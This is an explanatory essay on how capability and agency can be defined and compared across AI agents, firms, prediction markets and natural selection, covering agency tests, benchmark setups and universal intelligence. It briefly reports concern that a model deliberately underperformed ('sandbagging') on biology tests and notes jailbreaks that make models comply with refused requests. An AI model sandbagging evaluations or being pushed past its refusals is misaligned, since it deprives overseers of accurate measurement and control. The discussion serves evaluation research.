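# Defining and Measuring Capability Across AI Agents, Institutions, Markets and Other Processes

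## What is being compared, and what would a good definition do?

Capability is what a person, machine or organisation would reliably achieve on a stated task, under stated conditions and with stated resources. AI developers rank their systems by it. People also make capability claims about larger things, such as that a company outperforms any of its employees, that a market combines more knowledge than any one trader has, or that evolution produces better designs than engineers do. These claims may not mean the same thing or fit on one scale, even though they sound alike.

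Everything compared here is a *process*, meaning anything that turns circumstances into outcomes, whether or not it has goals. An *agent* is a process whose behaviour is well explained by goals it pursues, and which would pursue them differently if its actions had different effects. *Performance* is what a process did on one occasion. It is evidence of capability, but it can mislead, since a strong chess player sometimes loses to a weak one. *Power* differs from both capability and performance because it depends on the money, rights and allies a process happens to have.

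### Five systems

Five examples cover most of the range: a person, an AI agent, a firm, a prediction market and natural selection.

Most tests of ability use a person as the reference case. An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four properties of AI agents: they persist over time, act autonomously, pursue goals, and operate in open environments that contain people and other agents. Each property existed in earlier software, but their combination in one general-purpose system is new. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026), Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues summarised a workshop of more than 40 experts and found no consensus on the term "AI agent". Some definitions are based on tool use, others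 on perceiving, planning and acting, and others on continual learning. They recommend treating agency as a spectrum and warn that arguing over the label distracts from what a system can do.

A firm combines people, equipment and software under contracts and a common management. Its boundary is partly a matter of choice, such as whether to count contractors or rented software. Writers disagree about whether the largest firms already amount to superintelligences.

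In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if some event occurs. If a contract that pays one dollar on a candidate's victory trades at 63 cents, observers read the price as a 63% chance of victory, even if no trader holds that opinion. Natural selection is unlike the other cases. Heritable variants that leave more descendants become more common over generations, and the result can look designed.

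### Orderings, utilities, probabilities and bits

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better but does not show how much better one is than another. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, so the sizes of the differences are meaningful too.

The difference matters when a choice involves chance. A commenter on the forum post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example with five outcomes, A to E, ranked from worst to best. One option gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which option is better. If the outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both options average 2.4. Changing E's utility to 10 raises the second option's average to 6, and changing it to 3.5 lowers the average to 2.1, so the better option changes even though the ranking of the outcomes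 stays the same.

A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern gives conditions under which such numbers exist. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states it for "lotteries", meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose someone can compare any two lotteries, has no circular preferences, does not abruptly reverse a preference when probabilities shift slightly, and keeps the same preference when both lotteries are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Then there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. So "twice the utility" has no meaning by itself, and the theorem gives no common scale for the utilities of two different systems.

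A *probability distribution* assigns each possible outcome a share of a total probability of 1. The *bit* turns small probabilities into convenient numbers. An event of probability p has −log₂ p bits, which Levine calls its surprise, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. If eight outcomes are equally likely, the chance of getting the second best or better is 2/8, or 1/4, which is 2 bits. Bits from independent events add up, which makes them attractive as a common unit. But the count depends on the starting distribution, and the same result would be only 1 bit if its probability had been 1/2.

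### Three senses of "non-agentic"

Writers call markets, evolution and forecasting software non-agentic, and they mean different things by it.

Applied to a market, the word means that the market as a whole has no single goal. The traders have goals, usually profit, and may plan carefully. Their trading can produce an accurate price even if none of them cares about accuracy.

Natural selection lacks foresight, and so does gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter contrasts both with agents, which must weigh the uncertain results of their actions. Gradient descent only takes the next step that reduces the error, and in natural selection random mutations arise and some die out.

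A forecasting tool has a kind of foresight but takes no action. One example is a base language model, which is the product of the first stage of training. As Levine explains, it takes a piece of text and outputs a probability distribution over the next word or word-fragment, and training raises the probability it assigns to human writing. This can easily change. Developers train base models further to make chat assistants, and once someone connects a model's output to a browser or a bank account, its predictions have effects. "Non-agentic" in this sense describes how people use a system as much as what it is.

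A process can lack one of these three properties without lacking the others. Evolution changes the world but has no foresight, whereas a forecaster only makes predictions. An argument that one of them is safe or limited because it is not an agent therefore does not apply to the other.

### Tests of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the test that most later ones build on. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the thing's physical makeup. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.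 Dennett counts a thing as a believer in the full sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behavior.

That looks too easy to satisfy. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If we assume that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. He replies that this prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance lets us make predictions that we often could not make in practice any other way. In chess, it can cut a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

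A harder worry is that agency then depends on the observer's ignorance. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to anyone there. Dennett replies that they would still miss a real pattern, because a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements, all with the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

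Two refinements make the test stricter. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats the success of the stance as evidence of agency, not as its definition, just as a driving licence is evidence of an ability to drive but not the ability itself. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that talk of goals is justified where no single mechanism explains the same range of behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no one chemical explanation covers exactly that range. A thermostat meets this standard poorly, since one switch explains everything it does.

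*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that any test of outward behaviour is circular because it treats behaviour as the marker of agency, so a good mimic passes. This objection is strongest for questions of moral responsibility. A comparison of capability can accept mimics as long as they keep getting the results, and an experimenter can check whether they would still do so in changed conditions.

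Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two families of explanation. "Device" models map inputs straight to outputs, like a rule book. "Agent" models name a goal and derive the actions that would best serve it, with some allowance for error. Let D and G be the probabilities that the device family and the agent family give to the recorded behaviour. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence) gives:

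P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

They tried this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moved one square at a time. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps came out as a device, with odds of hundreds of millions to one. One that went straight to a balloon came out as an agent, with odds of roughly 900 to one. Another took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away and still came out as an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach. A triangle that moved at random was 92% likely to be a device, although neither family explained its movement well.

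One further trial shows how much the choice of explanation depends on the observer's assumptions. The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent explanation fitted this path far better when the agent models allowed for changes of goal, but the device explanation fitted the same path better when they did not.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises this method for considering only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fits the goal of stopping the water, so the method may wrongly classify it as an agent. Under the paper's causal test, an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

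The basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, ice sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for choosing left. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is an agent will switch to choosing left. Further interventions separate ends from means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

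A thermostat fails this test. Levine points out that if it is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will turn on the cooling whenever the temperature drops, making the room even colder. But Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built something else if they had known about the change. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes.

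The two formal tests can therefore disagree about the same object. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a strong candidate for the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of the network's weights. With its weights frozen, the network would probably fail the causal test. Language-model agents are a harder case because their weights are usually frozen in use too, but they can read that a command now has a different effect and change their plans, much as a person would.

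Whether gradient descent and firms count as agents is disputed. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that gradient descent is an agent acting on the network's parameters, by the standard of *Discovering Agents*. Another agrees that this follows from the definition but thinks it strays too far from what people mean by "agent". *Discovering Agents* uses a firm as a standard example of an agent, because it sets a price to maximise profit and would set a different one if customers became more sensitive to price. But a firm may not fit the definition, since perhaps only its pricing team adapts while the rest of the company carries on as before, or its managers pursue their own goals.

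The causal method cannot easily settle how many agents a system contains. When Kenton and colleagues applied their algorithm to a human and a robot with a shared goal, it wrongly merged them into one agent. They also describe a learning system in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. This system contains two agents when described in detail, but only one when described more coarsely. A firm raises both difficulties because its members can share a goal and it can be described at different levels of detail.

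Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the problem is general. An observer must decide where the system ends (for example, whether a person's stick is part of the person), which variables to use in tracing the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be credited with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism of the causal algorithm, which finds an agent in one version of the mouse example but not in another, although the two are essentially the same model. The paper proposes a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no answer.

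A claim that a firm or a model "is an agent" is incomplete until someone states where its boundary lies and at what level of detail they are describing it. This does not make agency a matter of taste. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists can measure it once they have stated the frame.

### What a good definition would do

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that would allow fair comparisons between humans and AI. Chen judges the candidates by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's four criteria for "explication", the replacement of a vague everyday concept with an exact one. An explication can be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false.

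*Similarity* requires that the new concept be usable in most cases where people used the old one, though the two can differ considerably. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept "fish", which once included whales and seals, with a narrower one that excludes them. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would fail the similarity requirement.

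*Exactness* requires clear rules of use that connect the concept to the rest of science, as molecular motion does for temperature. Chen adds that the wording should keep its meaning across the systems being compared. "Arithmetic calculation" does, but "memory" does not, because one can install more of it in a computer but not in a person. Keeping the meaning constant is harder with firms and markets, because a firm's knowledge is spread across its files and staff, while a market's takes the form of a price.

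*Fruitfulness* is a concept's usefulness in stating general laws. Carnap generally ranked numerical concepts above comparative ones such as "warmer", and comparative ones above simple classes such as "fish". He allowed exceptions because psychologists had devised exact tests, then abandoned them when the scores turned out to be unrelated to anything else. Chen checks whether researchers can afford to run the test, and whether a better score goes with better results in similar real situations. *Simplicity* comes last and is mainly used to choose between concepts that are otherwise about equally good.

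IQ shows that a measure can work for one kind of system and fail for another. Among people, scores correlate with academic achievement, and psychologists have found them very useful. An AI's score is much harder to interpret because the scale comes from the distribution of human scores, engineers have built systems specifically to solve IQ problems, and a model's training data may contain material close to the test. Chen concludes that a score of 130 need not predict the same things for a machine as for a person. The test also can't be used on infants or animals, and could hardly be used on a prediction market.

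Chen's own proposal defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. That may suit humans and AI agents, but natural selection doesn't make predictions, so the definition would not count its production of the eye as a sign of intelligence.

A more basic difficulty is that "capable" may not name a single concept. Calling a market more capable than a trader usually means that its prices are more accurate, while calling a firm more capable than an employee usually means that it gets more done. Similarly, Carnap found that scholars who seemed to offer rival definitions of probability were mostly defining two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and he held that no broader concept covered both.

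## What does it mean to say that a system can do something?

The word "can" has more than one meaning, even when applied to one system and one task. A baseball player who can hit home runs may be unable to hit one off the next pitch if the pitcher throws it out of reach. Philosophers would say that the player has the generic ability to hit home runs but lacks the specific ability to hit one off that pitch. Claims that an AI model, a firm or a market can do something are usually about generic ability, so what happens on a single occasion rarely settles them.

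On one analysis of ability, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in 1910, to say that a person can do something is to say that they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis to AI models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". They define trying so that it requires no will or intention, so the analysis might extend to markets and other processes.

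### What "reliably" rules out

Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict is weak evidence that he can, because a guess is right half the time. Ten correct verdicts in a row are much stronger evidence, since a guesser would manage that only about once in a thousand tries. One wrong verdict is also weak evidence that he can't, because an expert who is right 95% of the time still misjudges one vase in twenty, and Kevin may have been distracted or the room too dark.

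They also imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any text at all, including the correct answer to any question. If one success were enough to show that a system can do a task, this program could do any task that consists of writing text.

How reliable a system must be depends on the task. If the worry is that a model can write hate speech, a single case may matter, whereas a bookkeeping tool has to be right nearly every time. Measured reliability also depends on how successes are counted. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test on all five attempts. Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got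 each of them right four times out of five.

### What "tried" rules out

Kevin could judge every vase in a test correctly and still lack the ability. He may have memorised their labels, or be sorting by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Harding and Sharadin give similar cases from AI. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote so that the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. The later model GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of problems about cause and effect.

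A success counts only if the model was trying to do the task, meaning that its output is best explained as directed at that task. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test of whether the output changes when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer will change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". But if the user had first told it to answer 57 to every question, it will still answer 57 when the numbers change, so its original answer was correct only by coincidence. A model that adds badly still counts as trying to add.

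To test a model for a capability, the tester decides what counts as success, writes many queries and gives them to the model under several sets of conditions, such as different prompts. The tester then discards every output that was not an attempt at the task. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

Discarding non-attempts makes a large difference when a model refuses requests. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get around this with "jailbreaks", prompts written to make the model comply. A jailbreak doesn't teach the model anything, so the model must already have had the capability. Suppose a model refuses 600 of 1,000 requests and answers 380 of the other 400 correctly. It succeeds on 38% of requests but 95% of attempts. The 95% figure is the better guide to what the model can do, though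 it is weaker evidence if the model attempted only a narrow range of requests, such as the easy ones.

Deliberate failure is harder to handle. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that a slight drop in scores on some biology tests may reflect "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. The behavioural test could miss this. If a model works out each sum and then adds one, its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it would count as trying to add and failing. So would a model that multiplies instead. Testers therefore need cases in which rival explanations predict different outputs. For example, 24 + 33 has the same sum as 23 + 34 but a different product. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not settle the question, and that testers may have to examine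 the model's internal computation.

On this account, capability is also easier to prove than to disprove. One prompt that works reliably is enough to show that a model can do something, but after a hundred failed prompts, the next one might still work.

### An average instead of a conditional

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a definition that doesn't mention trying. A capability is present in a model M if its average score stays well above a baseline score τ and survives small changes of wording:

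E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

Here m is the score on query q with prompt p, and E is the average over a stated range of queries and prompts.

This is easier to apply, because the tester doesn't have to judge what an output was directed at. But its results can differ from those of the conditional analysis in both directions. A model that scores 90% with one prompt and 10% with each of nine others averages 18%. If τ is 50%, the model lacks the capability by this definition, while on Harding and Sharadin's account it has the capability and nine of the prompts fail to elicit it. Conversely, a model that has memorised the answers passes if it still recognises the questions after slight rewording. The result also depends heavily on τ. On a test with four options per question, a model that averages 40% scores clearly above the 25% expected from guessing but still gets most questions wrong.

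Balasubramanian and colleagues distinguish *latent* capabilities, which prompting or a similar intervention can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. Their "Master Key Hypothesis" is that a capability corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and that researchers can transfer this direction to another model. They measured how the activations of Qwen1.5-14B changed when they prompted it to reason step by step. They then converted this change into a corresponding one for the smaller Qwen1.5-7B and added it to that model's activations as it worked. The smaller model's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training. Its developers' own version, trained to follow instructions, scored 18.2% when prompted to reason step by step.

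### Things that do not try

People say that an enzyme cannot digest a certain protein, or that warm air can hold more moisture, without thinking that the enzyme or the air is trying to do anything. Harding and Sharadin mention such examples but leave open how to analyse them. Markets and bureaucracies are harder cases because the people in them do try to do things, though often not what the system is said to be able to do.

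Traders in a prediction market on an election are trying to make money, but the market can still pass the behavioural test for forecasting if its price moves when a new poll comes out and not when the exchange rewords the contract without changing its terms. The test can also show exactly what the market is forecasting. If the contract pays according to the official announcement, the price should follow evidence about what officials will announce, even where that differs from how people voted. The announcement and the vote normally coincide, as forgery and wear do in Kevin's collection.

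A market on a question that interests nobody may have no trades, and so no price. The lack of a price is more like a refusal than a wrong answer. To find out what the market could do, a sponsor can subsidise it, for example by offering to trade at prices that let well-informed people profit. The subsidy works like a prompt, but it also attracts new traders with knowledge that the market didn't have before, whereas a new prompt leaves a model's parameters unchanged. A claim that the market would produce the right answer with a large enough subsidy may therefore be about a different, larger market.

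In a bureaucracy, the obvious counterpart of trying is an order from above. Suppose a minister orders a tax office to pay all refunds within 30 days, and it fails because half the staff ignore the order. That failure should count against the office's capability, because getting people to work on the same task is a large part of what makes an organisation capable. We don't conclude that a person lacks an ability when they make no effort, but excusing the office in the same way would credit it with everything its staff could do if they all cooperated. The office might also meet the deadline by rejecting every difficult claim, in which case its output would be directed at the 30-day target and not at paying people what they are owed.

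One solution is to replace trying with a *trigger* that an outsider can observe, such as a prompt, a subsidy of a stated size or an order from a particular official. Everything that happens after the trigger then counts, including disobedience. This also works for natural selection. A population of bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic if it reliably does so after exposure to a stated dose for a stated number of generations.

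The conditional analysis still works in this form, but it loses the distinction it draws between "cannot" and "will not" for a person or a chat model. Bacterial evolution has no such distinction, and in the tax office "will not" applies to the staff and "cannot" to the office.

### Where the system ends

Whether Qwen1.5-7B could solve the extra MATH problems all along depends on how we classify the added activations. If they are only a condition, like a prompt, then it could. But they came from a larger model and change the smaller model's computation, so one could also say that the researchers built a new system. Neither definition of capability is enough to settle this, because both assume that the system's boundary has already been chosen.

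Harding and Sharadin define a language model as its parameters and architecture. They treat everything else as conditions, including the prompt, the method for choosing each next word and any filter on the output. They consider this division largely a matter of convention, and suggest counting a feature as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations. Where the line is drawn can change what the system is able to do. For example, a model may be able to produce harmful outputs on its own, but not when the system also includes a perfect filter that blocks them.

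ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the boundary can matter. The test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions, and gets credit for doing so in few moves. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work.

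The setup also affects the ranking. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup, with 81.2%. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one figure per model, lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2. The table also exaggerates the progress between OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6, at 7.78%, and GPT-6, at 99.95%. GPT-5.6's figure comes from the official setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.7% in the standard one.

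OpenAI argued that benchmarks always measure the technical setup as well as the model, as The Decoder reported, while ARC Prize defended a common setup as the fair way to compare companies. These positions are compatible, and ARC Prize now publishes scores from both a standard and an adapted setup. The standard setup compares models that all get the same minimal help. The adapted setup lets each model use the memory features its developer built for it, which is arguably closer to the position of the human players, who remember their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a third setup that let it write and run code, but treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools.

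How much one component contributes to a system's score depends on the other components. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the role of the harness, the software around the model, in GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, since GPT-6 Astra scored far above GPT-5.6 even without the adapted setup. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. In the adapted setup, it was at least 96.7% at every level of effort. At maximum effort, the adapted run also cost less, at about $17,300 against $26,100 for the standard run.

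Firms raise the same problem. Suppose a construction company's 50 employees can build hospitals only with hired electricians, rented design software and bank loans. Harding and Sharadin's rule gives some guidance, because the managers and permanent staff stay from project to project while the contractors change. The contractors are then part of the conditions, so a shortage of electricians could stop the company from building hospitals even if nothing inside it changed. The conditions also need to limit how much the company can spend, because with enough money it could hire or buy almost any capability, and such wealth is a source of power.

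Comparing two systems is confusing when one contains the other. If a firm uses an AI agent and we count the agent as part of the firm, the firm can do whatever the agent can, as long as its managers allow it. We then learn almost nothing about what the firm's staff contribute from the claim that the firm is more capable. To find that out, we would have to compare the firm with and without the agent.

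### The full form of a capability claim

A complete claim names the system and its boundary, the task, the conditions (including any trigger), the resources and the reliability. In symbols:

P(S succeeds at T | C, R) ≥ r

To say that system S can do task T means that, under conditions C and with resources R, S succeeds at T with a probability of at least r over a stated range of cases. The table applies this definition to three systems, using invented figures.

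| Part of the claim | AI agent | Construction company | Prediction market |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A language model and its memory software | Managers and permanent staff | The traders and the exchange's rules |
| Task | Finish an unfamiliar game in no more moves than a typical person | Build a 200-bed hospital that passes inspection | Price the eventual winner above 50 cents a week before the vote |
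| Conditions | A prompt to play, with no instructions | A signed contract, with contractors available at normal rates | Three months of open trading |
| Resources | $100 of computing per game | $150 million and three years | A $50,000 subsidy |
| Reliability | 95% of new games | 90% of projects | 80% of two-candidate elections |

In ordinary conversation people leave most of this out, and listeners assume what is usual for each kind of system. That can bias a comparison between a company and an AI model, because a listener may picture the company with all its equipment, staff and money, and the model with only a chat window.

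## Can general capability be a single number?

The formula P(S succeeds at T | C, R) ≥ r covers one task at a time. To say that a system is more capable in general, someone has to combine its results on many tasks, usually in a weighted average, where each task's weight is its share of the total. Suppose an AI agent, a firm and a market attempt the same three tasks and get these invented marks out of 10:

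| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| Firm | 5 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| Market | 4 | 5 | 9 | 18 |

With equal weights, the agent, the firm and the market all average 6. If Task 1 counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the agent leads with 6.75, ahead of the firm at 5.75 and the market at 5.5. The firm leads if Task 2 counts for half, and the market leads if Task 3 does. Because the ranking depends on the weights, a single number for general capability is only as well justified as the weights behind it.

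### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for weights that don't depend on any particular culture or species. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices this and changes its guess.

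They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could describe, including the probabilities of any random events. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This keeps V finite and means they don't have to choose how much early rewards count relative to late ones.

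K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a random string of that length almost certainly has no short program. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. A complexity of 10 bits gives a weight of 1/1,024, and 20 bits gives about one in a million.

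Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so their scoring already relies on the assumption that simpler patterns are better guesses.

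*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to choose the weights. The sequence example shows that people prefer simple explanations, but not that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one, such as running a hospital.

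The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it can only play chess, which is complex enough to have a tiny weight. A basic learning program that records which actions led to rewards scores higher than Deep Blue, since it can exploit regularities in many simple environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank, because the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

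Exact scores are also impossible, since no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a calculation can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

In principle, Legg and Hutter would apply the measure to any system that exchanges information in pursuit of goals. A firm could take such a test if its staff would work for the reward. A prediction market fits less well, because its output is a price and any reward goes to the traders, and natural selection doesn't fit because it doesn't pursue rewards.

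### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. The theory sets the language by choosing a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. With a 10-bit translator, switching lowers an environment's weight by at most a factor of 1,024.

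Much smaller changes can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent X expects a reward of 0.9 in environment A and 0.1 in environment B, while agent Y expects 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B. If A needs 2 bits and B needs 3, their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so these two environments add 0.2375 to X's score and 0.1375 to Y's. On a machine where A needs 3 bits and B needs 2, Y leads by the same margin.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals have almost no limit. They start with AIXI as defined on one machine and construct new weights that put, say, 99% on a single environment. In that environment, an agent that makes AIXI's first move never gets any reward again, and an agent that makes any other first move gets the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every agent with a different first move scores at least 0.99. A similar construction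 brings any computable policy, even doing nothing, as close as they like to the top score.

Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind these results are unnatural. The proofs show that bad choices of machine exist, but they don't show that two ordinary machines would rank agents very differently. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine, but they expected the differences between simple machines to be minor for highly intelligent agents.

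"Natural" also needs a definition. Requiring the machine to have a short translator to and from some standard machine makes the definition depend on the choice of standard. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a probability for each machine from the lengths of the programs that let machines simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter report that the stable set of probabilities he was looking for does not exist. They conclude that a universal intelligence score is relative to the reference machine.

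### No free lunch

A measure can give every problem in a finite set the same weight instead of favouring simple ones, but this can remove every difference between methods. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a result now called a no-free-lunch theorem. As *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) states it, all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible objective functions, meaning all the ways of assigning a value to each option.

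With three closed boxes, each either empty or holding a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. If all eight count equally, opening one box gives no information about the others, because an unopened box holds a prize in half of the remaining arrangements. Anyone who opens two different boxes therefore finds one prize on average, whether they choose the second box at random or by a clever rule based on what was in the first.

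The result changes when some arrangements count for more than others. If prizes usually lie in neighbouring boxes, a searcher who finds one should look in the boxes beside it. A search method's expected performance is its average result across problems, weighted by each problem's probability, so a method does well when it suits the problems with the most weight. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool, not an assumption about which problems occur in reality. He also discusses "free lunch" theorems, which identify cases where one method has an advantage over another in advance.

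Real problems are unlikely to cancel out as neatly as the boxes do. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact conditions under which methods tie when the weights are unequal, and concludes that we can't expect those conditions to hold. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that when the options form a continuous range, such as all possible doses of a drug, the tie also disappears except in a few extreme cases. So the theorems are no reason to think that a firm and a random process are equally capable at the tasks people care about. They do rule out ranking search methods without assuming anything about the problems.

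### Measuring something other than reward

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns instead of how well it performs. As Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, summarises the idea, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. In outline, for each task:

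learning efficiency = skill gained ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A program that masters a new game in 100 rounds scores higher than one that needs a million rounds to reach the same standard, and a program whose developers built in the winning strategy scores low. This scoring is a good way to tell whether a system will cope with the next unfamiliar game, but it doesn't measure capability, because all three programs are equally capable of playing the game once they can play it equally well.

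Legg and Hutter argue against putting efficiency into the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. Their formula leaves out the computing resources an agent uses, though it gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from data.

Chollet's ratio also needs a common unit of experience. One could count rounds of a game for a program, words of text for a language model and years of trading for a firm, but there is no obvious way to convert one into another. A firm can gain a skill immediately by hiring an expert. Whether the expert's training counts as the firm's own experience depends on where the firm's boundary lies.

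Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes another ratio, *intelligence density*:

I(S) = log N(S) ÷ C(S)

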